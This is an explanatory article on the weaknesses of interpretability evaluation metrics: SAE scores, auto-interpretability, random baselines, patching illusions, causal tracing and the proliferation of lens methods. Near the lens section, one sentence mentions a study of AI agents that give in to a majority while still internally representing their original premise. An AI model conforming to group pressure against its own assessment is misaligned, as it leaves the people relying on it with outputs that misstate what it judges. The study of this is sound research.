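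The SAE method removed about as much knowledge as an existing method that retrains the model, but did more damage to answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography. However, it seemed to increase the loss on ordinary web text less, so which method appeared to have milder side effects depended on the metric. A follow-up, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), reports that an altered version of the SAE method preserves harmless knowledge better than either. The negative result on unlearning may therefore be due more to how the features were used than to the features themselves.

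Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the DeepMind study and the unlearning study, so the three studies are not independent replications. But the DeepMind team had invested heavily in SAEs and had good reason to hope for a better outcome.

By December 2025, the team had concluded that its 2024 work on SAEs would have gone much faster if it had measured progress with proxy tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, instead of reconstruction at a given sparsity. It had improved the reconstruction scores but found it hard to say what a smaller error meant, or how small an error would be good enough. The team learned much more from the proxy tasks, including that SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. This evidence undermines the use of reconstruction scores as a general measure of progress, though they still measure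 how much information an SAE loses.

### Scoring a description

An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have automated the job:

1. Collect passages on which a feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model that can't see the activations, and have it predict when the feature is active in other passages.
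4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The result is usually called an auto-interpretability score, but its definition varies. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the original version in 2023. In it, the model predicts how active a neuron is at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Korznikov and colleagues instead have the model predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, and report the share of correct answers. Smith and colleagues correlate predicted and actual ranks. Scores under different definitions can't be compared.

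A vague description can also get a high score. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't. Suppose a description leads to the right answer for 45 passages in each group, scoring 0.90, but the feature is active in only one of every 1,000 ordinary passages. In a sample of 1,000, the description would have a 90 percent chance of identifying the active passage, but it would also wrongly pick out about 100 others. More than 99 percent of its positive predictions would be false.

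*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter standard to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. It required each neuron to be active on all texts about the concept in its description and on no others. It also tested whether changing the neuron's activation changed how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect.

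Another fault is that researchers usually sample features at random and report the mean score, which gives a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens the same weight as one that is active all the time. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE could score well this way by having many features for specific word pairs, even if it relied mainly on a few incomprehensible ones. For example, suppose 9,000 features are each active on one token in 100,000 and score 0.95, while another 1,000 are each active on one token in ten and score 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.87. But about 100 of the incomprehensible features are active on any given token, and almost none of the others are, so an average weighted by frequency is only 0.10. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

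### Good scores for random networks

The most serious challenge came from applying the whole procedure to untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. They then scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise for every token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

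The control scored close to chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks. The problem therefore seems to be worse in larger models, which are the ones researchers mostly want to explain.

(Heap and colleagues also report loss recovered, but they describe it as the increase in loss caused by the SAE divided by the increase caused by zeros. This is 1 minus the usual formula and would turn 0.98 into 0.02. They add that the score makes no sense for a random network, which predicts text terribly with or without an SAE.)

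As with probes, a random network still tells words apart, so a feature that is active only on the word "cat" is easy to describe and predict, whether or not the network knows anything about cats. To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature active on a single token has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models it generally stayed low. But the noise control also had consistently high entropy, and a feature that is active on everything isn't abstract, so the measure is useful only alongside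 another score.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to criticize the metrics. The descriptions are arguably correct, because a random network does respond to individual words. On that view, the score measures how easy a feature is to describe, and the mistake is to treat it as evidence of something the model has learned.

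In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tried a different baseline that kept the trained language model but made part of the SAE random. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder determines which direction in the activations the feature represents. Freezing either part at its random starting values prevents the SAE from learning it. The team mainly used SAEs for a Gemma model with about two billion parameters.

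| Part frozen at random values | Reconstruction | Probing with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Reconstruction here is the share of variance explained. The columns use different SAE types and sparsity levels, so values are comparable only within a column. The probing score, where guessing gives 0.50, is nearly the same for a fully trained SAE and a partly random one. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a given concept by luck.

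The editing test is more informative than its raw scores suggest. It tries to change one of the model's answers, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving its other answers about Paris unchanged. The score averages success at these two goals, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, SAEs with a frozen decoder gain at most about half as much as fully trained ones. The two kinds of SAE also differ clearly in reconstruction.

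Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, relying mostly on a third version. It lets the decoder's directions move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored 0.88 for descriptions and 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for a fully trained SAE. But the constraint still allows a lot of learning. A direction can meet it and have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it has learned, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The result is therefore weak evidence about random features. The fully frozen encoder is a fairer test of descriptions, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7.

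Automated descriptions remain in use. In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought, partly because automated descriptions predict when the neurons are active. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters asked whether this would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. The post also proposes testing whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, reading the prompt.

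### Patching a direction

Even a good description of a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Patching seems to show this, because researchers change the model's activations and measure the effect on the output. They often patch a single direction within a layer to find where the model represents something, such as which name should come next in the sentence about Mary and John. If patching the direction from one prompt to another switches the answer, they conclude that the direction represents the name.

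Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this inference can fail. In a simplified version of their argument, a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but a positive value would make later layers produce "Mary". The model computes the name elsewhere, so this layer plays no part in the answer.

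Patching the first number from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt does nothing, since no later layer reads it. Patching the second replaces 0 with 0. But a researcher can also patch along the diagonal between the two. For an activation $h$, a source activation $s$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h + \big((s - h) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

With $h = (-1, 0)$, $s = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the result is $(0, 1)$. The second number is now positive, so the model answers "Mary". The patch has used information that the model does not use to activate a normally inactive pathway. An algorithm that searches for the direction with the strongest effect will find this diagonal. One warning sign is that patching the entire layer would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the answer unchanged, so a single direction appears to have more effect than the whole layer that contains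 it.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in real language models, both on the names task and when the models recalled facts. They described a case in which patching a direction works as intended, and they didn't reject the method. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most people would consider correct. They attributed the illusions in the experiments to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions.

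The dispute hasn't settled how common the problem is in practice. Even if it is rare, the two-number example shows that a successful patch proves only that the direction *can* control the output, and the model may not normally use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that when one explanation gets a high patching score, an explanation that contradicts it could score equally high.

### Finding a fact and editing it

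Researchers can also use patching to decide where to intervene. In causal tracing, a method from 2022, a researcher gives a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer answers "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations at one layer and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back. If a lot comes back, the model seems to store the fact in that layer, and the natural next step is to change the fact by editing the layer's parameters.

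Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers that tracing identifies, and found almost no relationship. Edits often succeeded at layers with low tracing scores, and a layer's position in the network predicted success far better than its tracing score did. They also tried several other definitions of an edit, in case the first was a poor match for tracing, but the relationship remained weak at best.

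Tracing scores don't show which layer to edit. Of the claims discussed here, the claim that they do comes closest to being plainly refuted. The scores may still show where information about the Space Needle normally flows, because an edit at one layer can change a model's answer even if the fact isn't stored there. Makelov and colleagues suggested that some edits may work by activating a dormant pathway, as the diagonal patch does.

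### Null hypotheses and rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats most of these failures as statistical ones. Its authors regard an explanation as an estimate made from limited data, which should come with a null hypothesis and a measure of uncertainty, like any other estimate. The null hypothesis might be that a randomised network would do just as well. Suppose that a researcher randomises a network $B$ times and repeats the analysis each time. If $k$ of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

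$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

If 20 random networks all score lower, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If three of them score as high, $p$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and the finding is no longer convincing. The overlapping description scores that Heap and colleagues found in their largest model would probably fail this test, but their entropy measure might pass it in the later layers.

Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper says. Researchers can make more specific comparisons by randomising one block of the network, rotating the activations, shuffling the labels or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each rules out a different alternative explanation. For instance, a partly trained checkpoint can show whether a feature appeared before the model acquired the ability the feature is supposed to explain.

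Researchers also have to correct for the number of tests they run. The dead-salmon result came from testing many points in the brain without this correction. Testing 600 combinations of layer and direction at a 5 percent significance level should produce about 30 hits from noise alone. Standard corrections deal with this problem, and the paper describes it as the easy case.

The harder case is a network in which several explanations fit equally well. Suppose either of two attention heads can produce a behaviour without the other. A circuit containing only the first head gets a perfect score, and so does one containing only the second. Removing either head alone changes nothing, as with "superb" and "wonderful" in the film review. More data won't help, because both circuits pass the current test. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, or running more discriminating tests,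 such as removing both heads at once.

It puts this into a general formula for the error of an explanation $e$:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

The formula gives the average difference, measured by $D$, between the network's true answer $q(\mathfrak{C})$ and the answer $S_e(q)$ that the explanation implies, over questions $q$ about the network drawn from a distribution $\mu$. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness both fit this form, with different choices of question. Researchers can still choose questions that favour a particular explanation, but using the formula requires stating that choice, much as Shanklin and colleagues ask of attribution metrics.

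The paper argues that better methods won't remove the need for a statistical framework, because many of the proposed fixes, such as control tasks for probes and random baselines for SAEs, are already statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. Researchers who believe a network runs one particular algorithm, and so object to accepting several equally good explanations, still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. The two-head example shows that a perfect score may not provide it. Explanations judged by their practical usefulness need statistical testing too, since a result on a useful task can also be due to chance. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

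They also argue that these checks need not take much compute, because many of them reuse an existing model and take a single pass through it. This holds for probes and patching, but less so for SAEs, since comparing against a randomised network means training a new SAE on each random copy. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor for each SAE, so a single p-value based on 20 random copies would take around 240 hours.

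## What technical reasons lead researchers to invent a new metric?

Researchers would sometimes need a new metric even if they had nothing to gain from publishing. The existing metric may have a known fault, measure something different from what they want to know, or be impossible to calculate for a new kind of explanation. Other technical reasons explain why metrics accumulate, but aren't evidence that anyone needed the new ones.

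### No answer to check against

Without ground truth, researchers can sometimes show that a metric is bad, as Chan and colleagues did for the metric based on deleting only the top-ranked word, but they can't prove that one is right. Several metrics usually pass such checks, and researchers then have no way to tell which is best. Anyone who prefers a new metric can use it without showing that it is more accurate than the old ones.

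A lack of ground truth is a weak argument for adding a metric, because nobody can check the new one against the correct answer either. Researchers could still agree on a convention, such as deleting the top 20 percent of words and filling the gaps with the same placeholder. Their results would then be comparable, even if nobody could prove that 20 percent was the right amount.

### Explanations made of different parts

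Some metrics are undefined for some explanations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that most current tools work with learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, or with directions in a model's activations, and few work with individual neurons. The circuits that Barez and colleagues survey also have different components. The induction circuit consists of attention heads, while other circuits consist of learned features.

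The usual score for a feature's description also works for a neuron, since both have one activation per token. An attention head has no such number, because at each position it spreads its attention over the text so far and then adds a vector to the model's activations. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons why heads are harder to visualise than neurons. To score a description of a head, researchers must first decide whether the description should predict which tokens the head attends to or what vector it adds.

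Circuit sizes are also hard to compare when the circuits are made of different kinds of parts. Suppose one circuit for the Mary and John task contains 20 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, and another contains 300 of 300,000 SAE features (the circuit sizes are invented). The first uses 14 percent of the available parts and the second uses 0.1 percent. But one head can do several jobs and a feature is supposed to do only one, so the percentages don't show which circuit is simpler.

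Incompatible units are a good reason for a new metric, but only in some cases. The recovery score for circuits depends only on the model's outputs, so researchers can calculate it for both heads and features, as long as they state what they replace and with what. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes a track for testing how well a method finds where a model represents a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better on this track than the model's own neurons. They could not have discovered this if they had scored features and neurons on separate metrics.

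### Different questions about the same part

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" to the output for questions about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. That description could be accurate about the neuron's inputs without helping someone understand how the neuron affects the answer. It is therefore useful to have both a score for predicting activity and a score for predicting effects.

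People also want explanations for different purposes. Someone detecting harmful requests needs to know the detector's error rate on new kinds of request, while someone steering a model needs to know whether an intervention changes the behaviour and what else it damages. A method can succeed at one purpose and fail at another. Smith and colleagues found that SAE features made poor detectors but exposed a flaw in the training data.

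This justifies several metrics, but probably not hundreds. The many versions of comprehensiveness mostly share a purpose and differ in how many words they delete or how they fill the gaps.

### Repairing an older metric

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives a simple example of a justified fix to a metric. Deleting only the top-ranked word can't change the predicted class of "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", because the other two adjectives still support it. The comprehensiveness metric avoids this problem by also deleting several words at once.

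The case for replacing a flawed metric is strong when someone can show an example that the old metric gets wrong and the new one gets right. It is weaker when the new metric introduces its own fault, as remove-and-retrain did. Researchers may also fix the same fault in different ways, so one flawed metric can have four or five successors.

Zhou and Shah acknowledge that deleting words outright can produce unnatural text, but did so anyway because the method was popular. Reusing a metric can mean knowingly keeping its flaws so that results stay comparable.

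### Metrics that resemble the method

Wang and Wang (2022) argued that researchers introduced many metrics as by-products of new explanation methods, to show the methods' advantages. Researchers can do this without intending to rig the result. If they think a word's importance is the effect of removing it, they will naturally build a method that measures this effect and then judge explanations by the same effect.

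Zhou and Shah prove that no other method can beat word omission on two published metrics that closely resemble it. One removes the top-ranked word and measures how far the prediction falls. The other removes each word in turn and correlates the falls in the prediction with the importance scores. Word omission uses those falls as its importance scores, so its correlation is always 1.

A metric that measures what a method was trained to produce can still be informative if it comes with a suitable control. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik et al., 2025) trained SAEs to make a model's computations sparse, so that each output feature of a component depends on only a few input features. The paper then reported how sparse the computations were. The training goal would explain a high score, but it doesn't by itself explain why the paper found more sparsity in a trained language model than in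 one with random weights.

Zhou and Shah extend the point to metrics in general. They say that an explanation $e^*$ of an input $x$ "solves" a metric $m$ if no other explanation scores higher:

$$m(x, e^*) \geq m(x, e) \quad \text{for every explanation } e$$

If a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, then the explanation that scores best on it, $e^*$, is the best one possible. Researchers could then search for $e^*$ directly, instead of inventing methods such as LIME and testing them afterwards.

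To try this, Zhou and Shah subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness and looked for the word ranking with the highest result. The sentences in their film review data average 19 words, which can be ranked in more than 100,000 trillion ways. They therefore used a beam search:

1. Score each word as a candidate for first place.
2. Extend each partial ranking with every word that it doesn't yet contain.
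3. Keep the 100 partial rankings with the best scores so far, and repeat until every word has a place.

For 19 words, the search scores fewer than 16,000 partial rankings. It can miss the best ranking if that ranking scores poorly at the start. It still beat the existing methods, including SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Difference (high is good) |
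|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Word omission | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

(LIME's 0.682 isn't comparable with the 0.187 that DeYoung and colleagues reported for it. Zhou and Shah used a different classifier and averaged over every possible number of deleted words, from none to all of them.)

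One objection to searching for explanations that score well on a metric is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. The search might exploit quirks of the metric, or find words whose removal merely disrupts the model's output. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of both problems and found little. The search also did well on average on several other metrics, and its explanations were competitive on tests with known answers. However, the paper's main case study was one classifier on short sentences, so the search may do worse elsewhere.

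Anyone who uses comprehensiveness to choose between LIME and SHAP should therefore be able to explain why they don't use the search instead. One possible reason is that the search takes time, though Zhou and Shah reply that people mostly use explanations for debugging and auditing, where they can wait. Another is that comprehensiveness is only a rough proxy for a good explanation. That is reasonable, but it also means a small lead on comprehensiveness is weak evidence that one method is better.

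A researcher can make any method rank first, however bad it is, by constructing a metric that measures how close other explanations come to that method's own. When a paper introduces a method and a metric together, ranking first is little evidence that the method is good unless there is an independent reason to trust the metric.

This argument applies only where the search can run, which requires a metric that anyone can calculate from the input, the explanation and the model's outputs. Researchers can't run the search on a study of doctors, or on a benchmark that hides its answers from the method. Zhou and Shah recommend measuring how useful explanations are in downstream tasks.

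### From the Jacobian lens to the J++ lens

Several of these reasons apply to lenses, a recent family of methods that translate activations from the middle of a language model into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest is the logit lens. It applies the model's last step, which turns the final activations into a score for every token, to an earlier layer. The results are often gibberish in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) added a trained correction for each layer and presented the resulting tuned lens as more predictive and reliable than the logit lens.

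In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how small changes to a layer's activations affect the model's final activations, averaged over about a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

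Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last step gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to find the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model should answer "red", but if it works this out in two steps, it must first identify Mars. They wrote six sets of prompts with expected intermediate steps like this one. They counted a step as found at $k$ if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, then combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score. The J-lens beat the other two lenses on all six sets.

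Gurnee and colleagues also reported how well each lens predicts the model's next token, which is what the tuned lens is trained to do. The tuned lens was the best at every layer, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", and they have evidence for it. In the early layers, the tuned lens beats the logit lens only because it adds the same constant for every input. On the poetry prompts, where the next token is just a line break, the tuned lens found almost none of the rhyme words that the model was expected to be planning. Predicting the next token is therefore a poor test of a method for finding intermediate steps, and a new metric was justified.

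The new metric also has limits. Gurnee and colleagues know which concept a model would need to answer step by step, but the model might instead have memorised the colour of the fourth planet. So they also tested whether the lens directions affect the output. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Swapping one intermediate for another along the J-lens directions also produced the matching new answer more often.

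The next method, the R-lens, is meant to give clearer results in early layers. It changes how the Jacobian is calculated, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation to reduce the build-up of errors. Gurnee and colleagues had released their code and prompts, but *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) describes its own evaluations only as "similar in content" to theirs.

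| | J-lens | R-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Six sets | Five similar sets, without order of operations |
| Finding intermediates | Top $k$ at any layer, combined over many values of $k$ | Top 10 at each layer, averaged over layers |
| Removing a direction | Change in the output distribution | Loss of accuracy on 30 questions |
| Other tests | Swapping intermediates, predicting the next token | Share of meaningless tokens, comparison with probes |

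Averaging over layers instead of counting a success at any layer can reverse which of two lenses scores higher. Suppose a model has 40 layers. One lens ranks "Mars" first at a single layer and outside the top ten at the others. Another never ranks it above eighth but keeps it in the top ten at 20 layers. The J-lens paper's score favours the first lens because its best rank is higher. The R-lens average gives the first lens 1/40, or 0.025, and the second 20/40, or 0.5.

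Averaging over layers suits the question of how early a concept appears, but it also rewards exactly what the R-lens was designed to improve. The R-lens paper acknowledges that most concepts show up in later layers anyway, so the new lens is more useful for following a computation than for detecting whether a concept is present. Its lead would therefore probably be smaller on the original score. Even on the layer-averaged metric, the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models.

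Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It also adopts the R-lens's improvement and filters out spurious tokens. They say the J++ lens finds intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens "across our evals", but they don't name the evaluations, so readers can't tell whether they reused any. Those details matter because the filter alone could raise a top-ten score by moving up every token ranked below a deleted one.

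The R-lens team therefore reused the types of prompt and the general idea of the tests, but apparently no complete evaluation. People who used the J-lens for other purposes also changed the score, some with good reason. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It has to look for names that span several tokens, so it scores each name by the best rank among the first tokens of its main words. *RepBench* (2026) uses the J-lens as a detector. For each target, it uses one group of benchmarks to pick a word, then measures how well that word's score separates positive from negative examples on a held-out benchmark.

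In other cases the change makes the result hard to interpret. The post *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. This measure seems close to next-token prediction, where Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worst. The post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a second measure, but both the model and the metrics differed from those Gurnee and colleagues used, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

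The closest case of direct reuse may be an online chapter, *The Jacobian lens*, which tests a model with 0.8 billion parameters on prompt sets with the same names as the originals. On poetry, the J-lens scored 0.039 and the logit lens 0.031. On association, they scored 0.053 and 0.003. But the chapter takes a higher score to mean that a concept becomes readable "earlier and across more layers", whereas the original score ignores how many layers show the concept, so the chapter may be using a different metric with the same name.

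By late November there were enough lenses that mischief (2026) wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*. It recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark made for comparing such lenses.

### When a new metric is justified

A new metric is justified if the old one is undefined for the explanation in question, or if it measures something other than what the researcher wants to know. A repair to an existing metric is justified if it fixes a demonstrated fault without introducing a worse one. The lack of ground truth explains why old metrics stay in use and new ones face few objections, but it isn't a reason to choose any particular new metric. A metric's resemblance to a method explains where the metric came from, and is a reason to trust it less.

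A good reason to add a metric rarely justifies dropping the old one. Gurnee and colleagues reported next-token prediction even though the J-lens came last on it, so readers can compare the J-lens with the tuned lens on the older measure. The R-lens team could have reported the original score next to its own average, since both depend on how a lens ranks tokens at each layer. The team might have had to leave out some of the released prompts, because a single-token word for one model can be two tokens for another.

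## How do publishing and careers reward new metrics?

Several interpretability researchers argue that the need to publish, win grants and find jobs favours new work over checking and reusing existing work, but they rely mostly on their own experience. Nobody seems to have measured whether introducing a metric helps a paper get accepted or its author get hired.

### From conferences to web forums

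In computer science, a paper at a selective conference counts for about as much as a journal article in other fields. The main language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 papers in that track in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of the tracks it compared.

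Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML publish interpretability papers. NeurIPS has authors fill in a checklist, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reprints. One question is whether their paper contains everything needed to reproduce its main results. Authors don't have to release their code, but they must give others some reasonable way to repeat the work. A new metric meets this requirement if the paper describes it fully.

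Workshops attached to the conferences accept shorter and less finished work. The best known in language processing is BlackboxNLP, which began in 2018. Its *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include 28 full papers, one of which introduces CE-Bench, another benchmark for SAEs. CE-Bench acknowledges in its abstract that several automated evaluation methods already exist, but criticizes most of them for depending on an outside language model.

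Mechanistic interpretability has its own workshop, which drew more than 600 people in 2025, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the call for papers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025), the organisers asked authors to argue convincingly that their work furthers the field. They said in a later *Reminder* (2025) that they also welcomed rigorous replications, critiques, software and data sets.

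*Distill* was an online journal for clear and often interactive articles about machine learning. In 2020 and 2021 it published the Circuits thread, the series that launched circuit research. *Distill*'s founders had hoped that a journal would earn academic credit for explanations and visualisations, which universities often didn't count as real publications. By the time the editors paused the journal in July 2021, they no longer believed this (Distill, 2021). They thought that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative ones weren't swayed by a journal. The volunteer editors were also burnt out, having sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single article. They recommended that most authors publish their own work and ask colleagues for informal reviews.

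Some of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, which publishes its interpretability research on its own website. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* mixes full papers with preliminary notes and short updates. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, the team asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague shares in a few minutes at a lab meeting, and says it will probably never write papers about some of them.

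One result in that update has a small metric of its own. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five SAE-like features that looked alike, although suppressing only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They had a language model rank the features by how likely each was to be the right one, and scored the ranking as

$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

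Lower scores are better. Ranking the right feature second out of five gives 0.25, and random guessing averages 0.5. The language model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences. This scoring method is sensible for a preliminary experiment, but ten groups of features would be a poor basis for a standard test.

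Many other researchers post on LessWrong, a discussion site, or the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research. Criticism there usually comes in the comments, after publication, so no reviewer can insist on a comparison first. Informal work is now important enough that Barez and colleagues colour-code representative citations in their survey to distinguish formally published work from work that hasn't been peer reviewed.

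### Two communities with similar methods

Forum posts and conference papers also had different readers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied language models in similar ways but knew little about each other. The older community came from natural language processing, and from about 2016 its members examined models with probes, attention maps and studies of individual neurons.

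The other community began in computer vision, where Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit research from saliency maps. The approach was new in that field, but in 2021 the Circuits researchers turned to language models, which the older community had been studying with similar methods for years.

Many people who joined them came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they thought understanding AI could reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication in case it helped others build dangerous AI. Many language-processing researchers therefore didn't know this work existed. Popular guides for newcomers, meanwhile, often started the history of the field in 2021 or 2022.

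Activation patching shows how this could obscure earlier work. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year, but two teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also quote researchers who complained on social media that newcomers "reinvent" existing tools. Both come from the older community, so their account may be one-sided, but the publication dates support their main point.

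They document duplicated methods and findings but don't try to count duplicated metrics. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score and the recovery score for circuits are obvious candidates, since both measure how much of the model's behavior remains when only the chosen parts are kept. But the circuit score needed its own formula because researchers must replace activations instead of deleting words.

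Tests on random networks are another possible case of duplication. Researchers had used them on saliency maps and probes by 2018, years before they appeared in work on SAEs. But the newer work seems to have borrowed openly, since the title *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* clearly alludes to Adebayo and colleagues' paper on saliency maps. The split between the communities probably produced some duplicate metrics, but these examples don't show that it produced many.

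The newer community's name, "mechanistic interpretability," became an advantage. Charities linked to the effective altruism movement gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students were eager to work on it. Researchers from the older community increasingly used the label too. Saphra and Wiegreffe think money and social pressure encouraged this. That is some evidence that career incentives affect how people present their research, but not that they affect which metrics people choose.

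### Little credit for checking

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that replications, negative results and small corrections bring less prestige than novel papers and do little for a researcher's career, especially if they concern only a small part of someone else's paper. This "cleaning work" also takes time and money, while researchers face deadlines for novel papers.

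They don't apply the argument to metrics in particular, but it extends easily. A researcher who proposes a new metric can announce it as a contribution in the abstract, whereas checking whether an old metric still works on a new model is cleaning work.

One of their examples concerns the circuit GPT-2 uses for the Mary and John task. A researcher retested it with causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original difference between the two names' scores, so it looked less complete than it had under the original paper's metric. The researcher reported this in a comment on a LessWrong post, where people who cite the circuit could easily miss it.

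Online discussions can also mention earlier attempts. When Heap and colleagues' paper on SAEs and random networks came out, the researcher Samuel Marks wrote on social media that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". Anyone who searched only for papers might have missed some of those attempts.

Corrections are sometimes published as papers. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a small network. A third paper showed that both were partly right and that their experimental methods made them impossible to compare directly. But it also contributed a new framework, so it wasn't purely a correction.

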